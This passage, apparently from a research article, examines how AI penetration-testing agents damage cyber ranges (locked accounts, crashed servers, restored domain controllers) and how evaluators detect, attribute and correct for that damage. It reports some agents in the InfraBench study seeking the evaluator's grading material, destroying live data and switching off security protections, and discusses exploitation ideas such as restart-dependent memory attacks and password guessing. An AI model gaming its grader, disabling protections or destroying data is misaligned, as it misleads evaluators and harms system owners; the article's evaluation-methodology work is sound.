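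The attacking machine needs protection too. The one Happe and Cito used had a separate network connection for management, which they told the agent in its prompt not to use. If the agent had reconfigured that connection, it might have been unable to send more commands, even though every target still worked.

Sometimes the evaluator's software ends the session. Happe and Cito's program stopped every command after ten minutes, which would also close any connection the command was holding open. The agent sees the same lost connection as when it causes damage, but it didn't cause this one.

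### Changed settings, deleted files and corrupted hosts

Many attacks work by changing a password, a permission or a setting, so a change isn't necessarily damage. Suppose the agent resets the staff account's password because it couldn't discover the old one. It can now log in to the file server, but any program that still uses the old password will fail at its next login, perhaps hours later. If the database server depends on that program, the reset that allowed the agent to complete step 4 may prevent it from completing step 5.

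GOAD uses scripts that log in as simulated employees, and some attacks work by intercepting those logins. An agent that changed one of these employees' passwords could stop the traffic it needed, and no machine would report an error that mentioned the attack.

An agent can undo most changes of this kind if it knows the previous value, so NeuroSploit records that value before it lets a model change an account or permission. In the Opus 4.8 test, this safeguard allowed five changes, including one that gave an account administrator rights, and blocked two. It blocked one because the account was outside the agreed scope and the other because the model hadn't recorded the old value. None of the seven was necessarily harmful to the attack, so the count is better evidence of how often agents change things than of how often they break them.

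Deleted or altered data is harder to recover. An agent may delete files to hide its activity, overwrite one by saving its output under the wrong name, or alter a database to test whether it can. Unless the agent has already copied what it needed, only a backup or snapshot will help, and it may not have access to either.

A machine can also become corrupted without anyone deleting a file. If it crashes while writing, it may restart with half-written data, and a service that depends on the data may fail or give wrong answers. The memory of a running machine can also be corrupted. Shehada and Qian's virtual phone stalled after a successful exploit had corrupted its kernel. A restart clears corrupted memory but doesn't repair a damaged disk.

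Happe and Cito recommend rebuilding GOAD after every run because of the agent's "invasive and destructive actions". They don't list what the agent destroyed, so the phrase could mean anything from a changed password to an unusable server. Installing GOAD takes two to three hours, longer than the run itself. For the NeuroSploit test, dos Santos instead restored the network from a clean snapshot between runs.

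Neither study gives a damage rate, meaning the share of runs in which the agent removed something a later step needed. Dos Santos counts risky actions, which may not have caused damage. Happe and Cito published logs of every command and its output from six runs with each of five model configurations, so a reader could at least count the lockouts the agents noticed. The models date from 2025 at the latest, though, so that count would be weak evidence of how often current models lock accounts.

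## When damage makes the remaining steps impossible, and how to tell who caused it

Damage ends an attack only if it closes every remaining way to the goal. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, call this a dead end. *The FF Planning System* (2011) defines a dead end as a state that the program can reach and from which no sequence of actions achieves the goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle where the player can push boxes but not pull them, a box in a corner is stuck, and the puzzle is lost if the box belongs somewhere else. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) uses this example and describes a search program that entered a dead end, examined more than 300 further positions from it and failed to find a solution within its search budget.

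An agent attacking a range can waste its tokens in the same way. The planners' definition of a dead end sets no time limit, but every run on a range has one, so a range is at a dead end when no sequence of actions, including waiting, can reach the goal before the budget runs out.

Evaluators need to count a state as a dead end only when success is impossible, not when it is just unlikely. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses this test, under which a patient's state is a dead end only if death is certain whatever the doctors do. The algorithm in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) instead discards every action that might lead to a dead end, then marks a state as dead if the remaining actions offer no path to the goal. In the six-step range, the exploit for the database server might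 permanently crash the server, so the algorithm would discard the exploit and mark the whole range as dead from the start, even if it worked nine times in ten. The algorithm would do the same to any range with a fragile target on the only route.

Irreversible damage doesn't always make the remaining steps impossible. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), a study of robots that learn by trial and error, defines a state as irreversible if the robot can't get back from it to where it started. For example, the robots sometimes push an object off the table, where only a person can retrieve it. An agent that deletes a log file may likewise be unable to restore it, but the attack can continue if no later step needs the file.

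A range can also reach a dead end while every machine works. Many planning programs estimate their distance from the goal by ignoring whatever actions use up or destroy. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, examined 30 standard families of planning problems and found that in six of them, a program relying on this estimate can enter a dead end that the estimate doesn't reveal. Suppose an agent has one single-use login code left but must still log in to two machines. The estimate would show the goal as reachable because it ignores that the first login uses up the code. An evaluator who lists only what the agent has gained can make the same mistake.

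### Four cases of damage

Damage can make the remaining steps impossible, depending on what can undo it and whether the attack still needs the damaged part. In this table, "operator" means whoever runs the range for the evaluator.

| Case | Example in the six-step range | Is it a dead end? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can repair it | The agent fills the file server's disk with its own tools, which it can delete | Only if the repair leaves too little budget |
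| Time repairs it | The staff account locks for 30 minutes | Only if the wait leaves too little budget |
| Only the operator can repair it | The database server crashes before the agent gets in, and stays down | Yes, if every remaining route needs the server |
| No remaining route needs it | The database server crashes after the agent has copied the administrator's password | No |

Whether an agent can repair a failure depends on the access it has at the time. Restarting a stopped service usually takes administrator rights on the machine, so an agent that already has them can repair damage that would otherwise need the operator. In the six-step range, the agent has no access to the database server until its exploit succeeds, so it can't restart the server if a failed attempt crashes it.

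Much of the damage on a large range may not hinder the attack. Of the 156 hosts in *AgentCyberRange*, only 43 belong to an intended attack chain. The other 113 are decoys or supporting machines, and an agent that crashes one of them usually loses only time. The agent's task is to compromise as many hosts as possible, so if a crash makes one host unreachable, the agent may still be able to reach others. Evaluators of such a range have to check separately for each host whether the agent can still compromise it.

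### A second route and too little time

The six-step range has only one route, so if the database server crashes at step 5 and stays down, the AI cannot finish. If the designer adds a backup server that holds the same administrator's password and is reachable from the file server, the AI can still finish by going through the backup.

The hard case is a detour that the agent probably has no time to complete. Suppose the run lasts 120 minutes and the database server crashes in minute 70, which leaves 50 minutes. The evaluator's solution takes 30 minutes through the backup server, but the agent has taken three times as long as that solution on every earlier step, so at that pace it would need 90 minutes. The range is therefore not at a dead end, but the agent will almost certainly fail.

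Calling this state a dead end would excuse an agent for being slow, while ignoring the crash would hide that it may have caused the agent to fail. An evaluator can avoid both mistakes by recording how much time was left and how long the fastest known solution takes. If the crash had come in minute 95, even that solution would have taken five minutes too long, and the evaluator could reasonably have called the state a dead end, although someone might still find a faster route later.

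### Health checks from outside

To find out whether the agent can still reach its goal, evaluators can check whether the parts that the known routes depend on still work. In principle, they could instead search through everything the agent might still do, but this is impractical on a range of 20 machines. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* notes that identifying dead ends is NP-complete in many environments, so no known method is fast in every case.

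Evaluators can detect damage to the test network with health checks, which are automatic tests outside the agent's control. More thorough checks catch more kinds of damage, but every check misses some.

| Check | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|
| Ping the machine | A crashed service on a machine that is still running |
| Connect to the service | Missing data or a locked account |
| Log in with a test account and run a query | A lock on the staff account, or the loss of the one record that a step needs |
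| Look for the exact account, file or record that a step needs | A change that makes the intended flaw impossible to exploit |

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents as system administrators on 12 tasks that involved repairing or setting up servers, and found that a system can look healthy when it isn't. In one task, a storage system could look repaired while a hidden setting still slowed its recovery. Of the 18 combinations of model and agent software, 15 left hidden settings of this kind in place in at least one attempt. In another task, some agents trusted a status that read "approved" and never examined the outdated key behind it. A health check that reads only the status would also miss the outdated key.

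Health checks can also change the run. If a check logs in to the staff account every few minutes with the correct password, each login resets the account's count of wrong passwords, so the agent could guess far more often without causing a lockout. A check that used the wrong password would add to the count. On a network where the agent can intercept logins, a check that sends an administrator's password might give the agent a new attack route. It is safer to read the account's status on the domain controller through a management connection that the agent can't reach.

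Opening a database just to read it can destroy data. In one *InfraBench* task, the agent must recover a database from a write-ahead log, a file that holds recent changes before the database merges them into its main file. Opening the database before copying the log can trigger the merge and discard the data needed for the recovery. A health check that opened a damaged database after a crash could do the same, so it should work on a copy.

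*AgentCyberRange*'s software monitors whether targets are ready, but the paper doesn't describe the checks or how often they run. "Ready" often means only that a service has finished starting. If that is what it means here, the monitoring might miss a crash an hour later. The software also visits each host periodically to look for the markers that prove a break-in. A failed visit may mean the host is down, so evaluators could record failed visits as a basic health check with little extra work. They would have to allow for hosts that the range restarts on purpose.

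### Replaying a known solution

A replay gives stronger evidence than a health check about whether the agent can still reach the goal. The evaluator copies the whole range in its damaged state and runs a known solution on the copy, starting from the agent's current position. If the solution reaches the goal in the time the agent has left, the damage had not made the goal unreachable. Because the test runs on a copy, the agent can carry on undisturbed in the original range.

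The copy has to include the machines' memory. If the evaluator copies only the disks, each machine must restart, which may revive a crashed service and clear corrupted memory. The test would then show that a repaired range is solvable.

The solution script must also start with the same information and access as the agent. If the staff password is written into the script, but the agent deleted the only file containing it without ever reading the file, the script will succeed even though no agent could. If the agent has instead reset the password, a script that uses the old one will fail even though the agent can still log in.

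A failed replay is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that one solution no longer works. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes the same problem in a planning program, whose quick check sometimes reports a dead end when the goal is still reachable. This is rare in practice, so the planner normally relies on the check, but it runs a slower, fully reliable test before giving up on the whole problem. Evaluators have no such test for a range, but they can try every route they know. They should also repeat each failed attempt, since an exploit may fail by chance. If an exploit works 90% of the time on an undamaged server, the probability of three independent failures in a row is only 0.1%.

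On Zero Energy, which has no planned route, a known solution would have to come from an agent's successful run.

Replays can also show when a range became unsolvable. Xie and colleagues point out that every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. Similarly, an unsolvable range stays unsolvable unless the operator intervenes. An evaluator can therefore find the first unsolvable snapshot by binary search, replaying from the middle snapshot and discarding half of those remaining after each result. With hourly snapshots of a 42-hour run, this takes at most six tests. But a single wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, so it's worth replaying the snapshots on either side of the final answer several times each.

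### Reading the logs

Logs can show what the agent did shortly before a target failed. *AgentCyberRange* routes all traffic between the agent and its language model through a program that saves each exchange with a timestamp, including the model's inputs, replies and tool use. An evaluator could compare these timestamps with the time of the first failed health check. The record covers only what the agent did and learned, so a service failure may not appear in it until the agent next uses the service, possibly long afterwards. Logs on the target can show when the service failed, unless the crash prevented the last entries from reaching the disk or the agent deleted them.

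Gao and colleagues reviewed action logs on a large scale. They had scheduled 648 attempts and had action logs for 515 of them, containing 16,511 commands. A language model judged candidate commands against seven categories of dangerous behaviour, such as destroying files, disrupting the network and restarting services unsafely. The retained findings cover 27 commands in 16 attempts:

| Type of flagged command | Number |
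|---|---|
| Looking for or using the evaluator's grading material | 22 |
| Destroying files | 3 |
| Switching off security protections | 2 |

Only the three file-destroying commands, which include commands to delete live database data and to wipe a machine so that it would rejoin its group, resemble the damage at issue on an attack range. There may have been more damage than these three commands indicate. Gao and colleagues warn that a run without a flag wasn't necessarily safe, because they have no complete record of which unflagged commands the judge reviewed. Coverage was also uneven, and for one model they had action logs from only one of its 36 attempts.

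Their own results show how much a log review can miss. In the database recovery task, 13 of the 18 combinations lost recovery data at least once by running a diagnostic tool too early, but the log review flagged destructive file commands in only two. The command that opens a database looks ordinary in a log, and the harm is visible only when someone examines the database afterwards. A reviewer of attack logs would have the same trouble with an exploit that seems to have failed harmlessly but has corrupted the target's memory.

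### Agent, infrastructure or both

When a target fails during a run, the cause may be the agent, the infrastructure or both. For example, both contribute when the agent crashes a badly built service with an ordinary request that any member of staff could have sent.

To separate agent failures from infrastructure failures, *AgentCyberRange* records how each run ended, for example in success, a timeout, a failed login to the model provider or an exhausted step limit. This works well for a failed login, which has nothing to do with the agent's skill, but less well for damage inside the range. An agent that spends its last hour attacking a server that is down will run out of time or steps, and its record will look like that of an agent that was merely slow.

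In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) gave infrastructure errors their own verdict in a test of 600 runs against 20 small vulnerable programs. They traced the errors to the connection with the language models, repaired it and repeated the affected runs until no errors of this kind remained. Repeating these runs is reasonable because the targets didn't cause the errors. However, the published tables all show zero infrastructure errors, so readers can't tell how many runs originally failed this way.

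Gao and colleagues instead decide by when the failure happens. If something fails before the agent starts, they leave the attempt unscored and run it again. Once the agent has started, they grade whatever state it leaves the environment in, so that it can't get a second attempt by breaking things. If the damage is so bad that the grading program can't run, the attempt scores zero.

This rule is easy to apply and hard to exploit, but it also attributes to the agent any infrastructure fault that happens while it is working. The tasks scored this way typically last 30 minutes, so the error is probably small. If such a fault occurred once in 1,000 hours on average, it would affect about 0.05% of half-hour attempts. It would affect about 4% of Zero Energy runs lasting 42.6 hours, so long runs need a better way to assign the cause.

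### Counting failures on fresh copies

The evaluator can repeat the agent's actions on fresh copies of the range and count how often the target fails. The evaluator should then compare that failure rate with the background rate on copies without an agent, and with the rate on copies that receive the agent's ordinary requests, such as correct logins and normal database queries, but not its scans and exploits.

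Suppose the database server crashed in minute 70. The evaluator runs 20 fresh copies under each condition, for 70 minutes each. The table shows how many copies had a server crash in each of three invented outcomes.

| Likely cause | No agent | Ordinary requests only | All the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's attack | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| The agent and a badly built service | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
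| Infrastructure | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In the first row, the crash rate is 70% with the agent's actions and 5% without them. If background crashes occur at the same rate in both groups, they account for at most 5 of those 70 percentage points, or about 7% of the crashes, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the agent caused the crash. In the second row, ordinary requests crash the server most of the time, so the designer should repair the service before testing another agent. In the last row, the server is about as likely to crash when nobody is attacking it as when the agent is.

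Twenty copies are enough for differences this large. The 95% confidence intervals in the first row are about 46% to 88% with the agent's actions and 0.1% to 25% without. Three copies would be too few. If the server crashed on two of three copies with the actions and none of three without, chance alone would produce a split at least that strong in the same direction one time in five. Rare crashes are harder to attribute. An attack that crashes the server 5% of the time has a 36% chance of causing no crash in 20 replays (0.95^20), so seeing no crashes wouldn't rule out the agent as the cause.

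A replay also has to behave like the original run. Some recorded commands contain values that worked only once, such as a login session ID, and the replay program must replace them with current ones. It must also preserve the timing, because ten scans at once strain a server more than ten in a row. Targets that always reset to the same state, like those of David and Gervais, remove one source of variation.

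The example takes 70 hours of range time. Replaying a 40-hour run 60 times would take 2,400 hours, most of which an evaluator can save by starting from a snapshot taken an hour before the crash. But the agent may have caused the damage before the snapshot, for instance by starting a program that slowly fills the memory. The copies without further agent actions would then crash too, and the evaluator would wrongly blame the infrastructure. If those copies crash often, the evaluator should repeat the test from an earlier snapshot.

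## What automatic restart and hardened targets do to a result

Evaluators can keep a single crash from deciding a run by repairing the test network while the agent works, building targets that rarely fail, or making the agent more careful. All three methods save runs that would otherwise get stuck, but they also change what a run measures.

| Intervention | What the agent notices | What the run no longer measures |
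|---|---|---|
| Restart the failed program | A short interruption | Whether the crash would have ended the attack |
| Restore one host from a snapshot | Its session and files on that host are gone | Whether it could have repaired the damage or found a way round it |
| Return the whole range to a checkpoint | Recent changes on every machine are gone | The lasting effect of anything it did since the checkpoint |
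| Switch off account lockout | Wrong passwords never lock an account | Restraint in guessing passwords |
| Raise disk limits | More free space, if it looks | Whether it keeps its files and traffic small |
| Substitute a stabler service | Usually nothing | Skill at exploiting the fragile service |
| Tell the agent to avoid damage | An extra instruction | How careful it is without being told |
| Block harmful actions in its software | Refused or delayed actions | The model's own judgement about those actions |

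### What survives a restart or a restore

A supervising program can detect that the database server has stopped and start it again, usually within seconds. The restart doesn't change the disk, so the agent's markers and files remain there, along with any damage. The agent loses only the sessions that ran inside the crashed program.

Restoring the host from a snapshot repairs its files but also removes the agent's tools, sessions and markers, along with any accounts the agent created there. Passwords the agent has already copied to its own machine still work, unless the restore reverses a password change. In *AgentCyberRange*, the software checks hosts periodically and counts a host as compromised once it finds the agent's marker, so a restore can erase only proof left since the last check.

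Restoring the whole range to a checkpoint returns every machine to the same moment, but not necessarily the agent, because the model's record of the run is normally stored outside the range. If the evaluator rewinds only the range from minute 70 to minute 60, the record still shows which exploit crashed the server and includes any password the agent found in those ten minutes. The evaluator can rewind the record as well, but this gives the agent a second try at the part that went wrong.

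### Why restoring one Windows machine can break the network

On a Windows network, restoring a single machine can do more harm than the agent did. The most serious case is restoring a domain controller. A company often has several, each with its own copy of the database of accounts, passwords and groups, and they send their changes to one another. Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)* explains that each controller numbers its changes in ascending order and that its database has an identifier. The other controllers record the highest number they have received from that database and request only changes with higher numbers.

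Restoring a controller from a snapshot sets back its change counter but not the other controllers' records of that counter. The restored controller then reuses old numbers for new changes, so the others never copy those changes.

Microsoft's *A Windows Server domain controller logs Directory Services event 2095* gives an example with three controllers. The first creates ten accounts, which are changes 1 to 10, and an administrator then saves an image of its disk. Changes 11 to 50 follow, including password resets for all ten accounts, and these changes reach the other two controllers. The first controller then fails, and the administrator restores it from the image.

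The restored controller now lacks changes 11 to 50. The other controllers don't send them back, because those changes came from this controller. A login with a new password fails if the restored controller handles it and succeeds if another one does. The standard monitoring tools report no errors. In a range, an agent that had reset a staff password could find that it works only some of the time because the controller was restored.

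Windows can often detect the reused numbers. It then stops the restored controller from exchanging changes with the others and pauses one of its login services. This protects the other controllers but leaves the range with a partly disabled controller. Windows can also miss the reuse, as in an example from Microsoft's *Virtualizing domain controllers with Hyper-V*. A controller is at change 2,000 when someone takes a snapshot, and it then adds 100 users. After the restore, it adds 150 different users and reaches 2,150. The other controller requests only changes above 2,100, so it misses the first 100 of the new users, and nothing looks wrong.

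Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Architecture* describes a safeguard introduced in Windows Server 2012. The software that runs the virtual machines gives a restored machine a new identifier. When the domain controller on that machine detects that the identifier differs from the one in its database, it gives the database a new identity code, so the other controllers request all its new changes. It also retrieves its lost changes from them.

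This keeps the copies consistent but can defeat the purpose of the restore. If the agent deleted an account and the deletion had already reached another controller, the restored controller will receive the deletion again. The evaluator would have to recover the account separately.

The safeguard has other limits. According to Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Deployment and Configuration*, a restored controller needs a working partner that accepts changes, and it permanently loses any changes it hadn't yet sent. Administrators also shouldn't restore all of a domain's controllers at once, because each will wait for another to supply the shared folder of policies and login scripts.

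Returning a whole range to a checkpoint restores every domain controller at once. *The Active Directory VM Generation-ID, part 4* (Nobel, 2025) describes how isolated labs can avoid the problems this causes. The operator shuts down every machine before taking the snapshots and switches off the Generation-ID safeguard on each controller. The controllers' counters agree after a restore because they all go back together. With the safeguard off, an evaluator cannot safely restore one controller alone, because nothing would correct its counters.

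Ordinary Windows machines can have a similar problem. Each has its own domain password, which it changes every 30 days by default. Microsoft's *The trust relationship between this workstation and the primary domain failed* explains that restoring a machine to a time before such a change brings back the old password, which the domain rejects. The usual fix is to remove the machine from the domain and add it again.

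If the range's snapshots are more than 30 days old, many machines may change their passwords early in a two-hour run. Restoring the file server to its original snapshot could then make step 4 of the six-step range impossible. Evaluators can avoid this by taking fresh snapshots once the range has settled, or by turning off automatic password changes.

### Targets that don't fail

Switching off account lockout stops an agent from locking accounts, but it may also let the agent break in by guessing passwords. Under the rules on dos Santos's test network, an agent could make 16 guesses per account in two hours without locking it. With lockout off, an agent making one guess per second could make 7,200 in that time, enough to work through a list of common passwords. The change is harmless only if no useful account has a password on such a list.

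Shortening the lock from 30 minutes to five is a milder alternative. An agent that guesses carelessly then loses some time but probably not the run. Windows doesn't allow the counting window to be longer than the lock, so the window has to shrink too. This gives the agent up to 96 safe guesses in two hours, more than 16 but far fewer than 7,200.

Raising disk limits distorts the result much less, since few evaluators want to know how well an agent manages disk space. They can also cap the size of logs and delete old crash dumps. If a program writes without end, though, a larger disk only postpones the failure.

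Replacing a service with a more stable one can change the result the most. Suppose the agent has to corrupt memory to exploit the database server, and the evaluator replaces that server with one that has a command execution flaw. The crashes stop, but an agent that is poor at memory exploits may now get through step 5 easily. The step's difficulty has changed, so evaluators can't compare its results with those from the original server.

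A hardened target is meant to keep the original flaw while limiting the damage from a crash. For instance, the evaluator could make the server handle each connection in a separate process, so that a crash ends only that connection. To check whether this has changed the difficulty, the evaluator can run a known solution 20 times against each version. If it succeeds 18 times on the original and 5 times on the hardened version, the hardening has partly closed the flaw.

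### A more careful agent

Telling the agent to avoid damage doesn't change the range. It is also fairly realistic, because a competent attacker who wanted the agent to finish would probably tell it the same thing. But the instruction may make the agent too cautious. In the six-step range, an agent that won't risk crashing the database server can't get past step 5.

Software such as NeuroSploit goes further by blocking or delaying some of the model's actions, so the score measures the model and the software together. By dos Santos's own count, three Claude Opus models completed between 21% and 54% of 14 kinds of attack unaided, and between 96% and 100% with NeuroSploit. The tool also supplies detailed attack instructions, so blocking alone can't explain the rise. But the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 32 percentage points to less than four, a difference that an evaluator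 comparing models could easily miss.

### How much a restart adds

Suppose the agent has time for three attempts on the database server. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, crashes the server with probability 0.3 and fails harmlessly with probability 0.3.

If a crash is final, the agent gets a second attempt only after a harmless failure, and a third only after two. Its chance of success within three attempts is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3² × 0.4 = 0.556. If the server restarts after every crash, any failure allows another attempt, and the chance is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.784. The restart adds almost 23 percentage points, although the agent is equally skilled in both cases.

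In general, let *s* be the probability of success on each attempt, *c* that of a crash, *h* that of a harmless failure, and *n* the number of attempts. The agent's chance of success is then:

- *s* × (1 − *h*ⁿ) / (1 − *h*) if a crash is final
- 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ if the server always restarts

With more attempts, the first figure levels off at *s* / (*s* + *c*), while the second approaches 1. An agent with enough time will therefore almost always get into a server that restarts, even if its exploit is poor. The table adds two intermediate policies.

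| After a crash | Three attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The server stays down | 0.556 | 0.571 |
| The server restarts once, then stays down | 0.748 | 0.816 |
| The server always restarts | 0.784 | 1 |
| The evaluator rewinds the range and doesn't count the attempt | 0.921 | 1 |

Most of the gain over three attempts comes from the first restart. Rewinding raises the chance of success more than restarting does because a crash doesn't use up an attempt. Only successes and harmless failures count, so the chance of success on each counted attempt rises to 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57.

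The time a restart takes also affects the result. Suppose the agent has 30 minutes left, and each attempt and each restart takes ten minutes. The agent has time for one more attempt if the target crashes on the first, but none if it crashes on the second. Its chance of success is then 0.676, roughly halfway between its chances with no restart and with an instant restart.

Restarts can change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose a second agent succeeds on 30% of attempts and never crashes the server. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 0.657 whether or not the server restarts. The first agent's chance is 0.556 when a crash is final and 0.784 when the server restarts, so the second agent scores higher only when a crash is final. An evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because the gain from restarts depends on how often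 each agent causes crashes.

### Attacks that depend on a restart

These formulas assume that the agent learns nothing from a crash, but it may learn a good deal, and some attacks depend on this. Bittau, Belay and colleagues, in *Hacking Blind* (2014), showed that an attacker can exploit certain memory flaws in a remote service without a copy of the program or its source code, provided that the service restarts after a crash. A summary of the paper, also called *Hacking Blind* (2016), explains that each attempt reveals only whether the service crashed. With enough attempts, the attacker can learn what they need for a complete attack.

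Suppose an agent must guess a secret number between 1 and 256, and every wrong guess crashes the target service.

| After a wrong guess | Chance of success within 256 guesses |
|---|---|
| The service stays down | 0.4% |
| The service restarts with a new number | 63% |
| The service restarts with the same number | 100% |

The secret number stands for whatever the attacker doesn't know about the program's memory. A server that only replaces a crashed worker process may keep the same memory layout, whereas a full restart usually produces a new one. Restoring a snapshot that includes memory brings back the old layout every time, so repairing crashes this way may make the target easier to attack than an ordinary restart would.

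An automatic restart can open a route that didn't exist in the original design. In the six-step range, an agent with no knowledge of the database program would have almost no chance at step 5 if the first crash were final. With unlimited fast restarts, it might get through by probing repeatedly.

### Why evaluators intervene anyway

The extra successes in these examples are also the main reason to intervene. If a crash is final, 44% of runs in the three-attempt example stop at the database server, and evaluators can't learn from those runs whether the agent could have handled step 6. With three equally fragile targets in a row, only 17% of runs get past them all (0.556³), compared with 48% if the targets restart (0.784³).

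To see ten runs get past the third target, an evaluator would need about 58 runs on average without restarts and 21 with them. AISI put the price of a full run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at $85, so the totals would be about $4,900 without restarts and $1,800 with them. The saving would be smaller if the evaluator stopped hopeless runs early. The evaluator could also start some runs beyond the fragile target and give the agent the access it would have gained there. Those runs would test the later steps directly but not the whole chain.

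Restarts also make runs easier to compare when the infrastructure is unreliable. A service that fails for reasons unrelated to the agent comes back in every run, so the evaluator doesn't have to investigate each failure before using the result. This works only if the same rules apply to every agent. If a person restarts servers by hand, some agents may wait two minutes and others two hours.

### Restarts in companies, exams and *AgentCyberRange*

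For many services, restarting after a crash is more realistic than staying down for the rest of a 40-hour run. An attacker can't ask a company to repair its database server, but the company has its own reasons to do so. Many web servers automatically replace crashed worker processes, and systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, can restart a service that fails. The Windows honeypots that crashed in the BlueKeep attacks also rebooted.

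On real systems, though, a supervising program may wait before restarting a service and give up after several failures in quick succession. This could stop an attack that needs hundreds of crashes, but would hardly affect an agent that needs three attempts. Evaluators can make a range more realistic by copying the restart settings of the kind of company it imitates. Restoring a snapshot within seconds is harder to justify, because a company recovering a server from backup will usually take longer and may look for the cause first.

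Human security testers can often reset machines too. OffSec, a company that certifies them, lets candidates in one of its exams return machines to their original state through a control panel. According to OffSec's *OSEP Exam FAQ*, the panel lists machines in groups, and candidates can't reset them individually, because the machines depend on one another. Another OffSec exam lasts 23 hours and 45 minutes, according to the company. Pentest Notes, an unofficial set of study notes, gives a limit of 24 resets for that exam, which candidates can renew once. If the notes are accurate, that allows about one reset an hour before renewal.

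Unlike automatic restarts, these resets require the candidate to work out that something is broken and decide whether a reset is worth the loss of access. Evaluators could give an agent the same option to learn whether it can tell a damaged target from a working one it has failed to exploit. But an exam is supposed to measure a person's skill, so examiners have good reason to forgive a crash. Evaluators who want to know what a model could do to a real company have less reason to forgive one, unless the company's own systems would have recovered.

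*AgentCyberRange* uses restarts to make the attack harder. Some hosts restart periodically, so the agent has to prepare a way back in, such as a connection it can re-establish. The paper lists this skill for only one of its eight ranges, a network of 20 hosts. It doesn't report how often the hosts restart or how many agents lost access because of a restart.

These scheduled restarts presumably also revive services that the agent has crashed. In a single run, an agent could therefore lose its foothold on one host and regain a broken target on another. If the evaluator runs a health check just before each scheduled restart, they can tell which restarts also repaired something.

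## The case for letting damage stand

An automatic restart gives an agent second chances that a real intruder might not get. That is the main reason to leave a crashed service down and a locked account locked. The argument has four parts:

1. Intruders on real networks lose access when they break things.
2. Breakage also alerts the people defending the network.
3. Avoiding damage is therefore part of the skill that makes an attacker dangerous.
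4. A test that repairs damage overstates that skill.

Happe and Cito defend much of this when they explain why they tested their agent on GOAD and not on a simpler, synthetic network. In one of their examples, an agent might get in by guessing "winter2022", while "winter2022!" would fail at once because of a strict lockout policy. If the evaluator has switched lockout off, the near miss has no consequence and the test becomes less realistic. The example is exaggerated, since a policy with a threshold of five allows four wrong guesses, but an agent that makes many near misses will eventually trigger a lockout.

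Their other example is EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. They describe its chance of success as low and warn that it may crash the target, which ends the current attack and can prevent later attacks that need the same machine. They don't give a crash rate. They also don't discuss automatic restarts, because their complaint is about synthetic networks that ignore instability. But a range that instantly restarts every crashed service also removes the consequences of a crash.

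### Whether intruders lose access

A company will probably bring a crashed server back. If a program restarts it, the vulnerable service returns unchanged. But an administrator may also investigate the crash, install a missing update or change stolen passwords. A range that only restarts services therefore restores the attacker's target but omits the administrator's work that could hinder the attack.

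An attacker who doesn't mind which company they get into has less to lose from a failed attempt. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular, assumes attackers of this kind. The companies gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten websites to break into, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident, and the models solved nine. The paper reports the expected cost of one success, including the cost of failed runs. Wiz and Irregular consider this the relevant measure when attackers can go after many systems, "retry without consequence" and need to succeed only occasionally.

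On three of the websites, the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, at about $2 a run. At those rates, five independent runs would include at least one success 83% to 99% of the time, so Wiz Research and Irregular count these challenges as solved. It is reasonable here to assume that a model can retry without penalty. The flaws were an open folder, a mistake in how a site handled login sessions, and a server that attackers could trick into fetching internal data, and a failed attempt to exploit any of them probably leaves the website running.

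The assumption would be wrong for a fragile target. If half of all failed runs made the target permanently inaccessible, an agent with a 30% success rate would break in at most 46% of the time, however many runs the attacker paid for.

Carelessness matters less when an attacker has several possible victims. The agent in the earlier three-attempt example gets into a server 56% of the time if a crash is final and 78% if the server restarts. That difference is large for an attacker who wants one particular company, but an attacker with five similar companies to choose from would get into at least one of them 98.3% of the time without restarts and 99.95% with them. Without restarts, the attacker would have to try about 1.8 companies per success on average, instead of 1.3.

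### Whether breakage alerts defenders

Crashes sometimes expose an attack. Kevin Beaumont discovered the BlueKeep campaign partly because his honeypots crashed, although he had set those machines up to catch attackers. Happe and Cito write that real attackers avoid guessing large numbers of passwords against live accounts, because the guesses lock people out and are easy to detect. If an agent locked all 23 accounts in GOAD's main domain at once, even a company without monitoring would hear about it from its staff.

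A single crash is a weaker warning because services also fail for ordinary reasons, and if a program restarts one within seconds, an administrator may never look at it. Wiz Research and Irregular think a handful of repeated runs against a website is unlikely to set off alarms, though they don't report testing this.

Monitoring can also catch intruders who break nothing. The two companies describe a real incident in which an attacker logged in to a messaging service with a default password and found cloud credentials in the messages. Monitoring software flagged a Linux server because requests in its name came from a Mac at an unfamiliar address. An agent that never damaged a target could be caught in the same way, so the amount of damage in a run is a poor measure of detection.

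Evaluators need defenders in the range to measure detection directly. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports tests with AI agents as defenders, whose effect depended on the scenario and the quality of their actions, not just on their presence. The evidence is still thin, because there were only two scenarios at each level of difficulty and Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every experiment that simulated an advanced intruder. The paper leaves open whether instructions alone can make an agent evade defenders realistically.

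### Whether avoiding damage is part of the skill

How quiet a human tester needs to be depends on the job. Happe and Cito contrast vulnerability scans, which are loud and easy to detect, with red-team exercises, where the defenders don't know about the test and the testers have to avoid detection. Someone who is good at vulnerability scans may therefore be very bad at red-team exercises.

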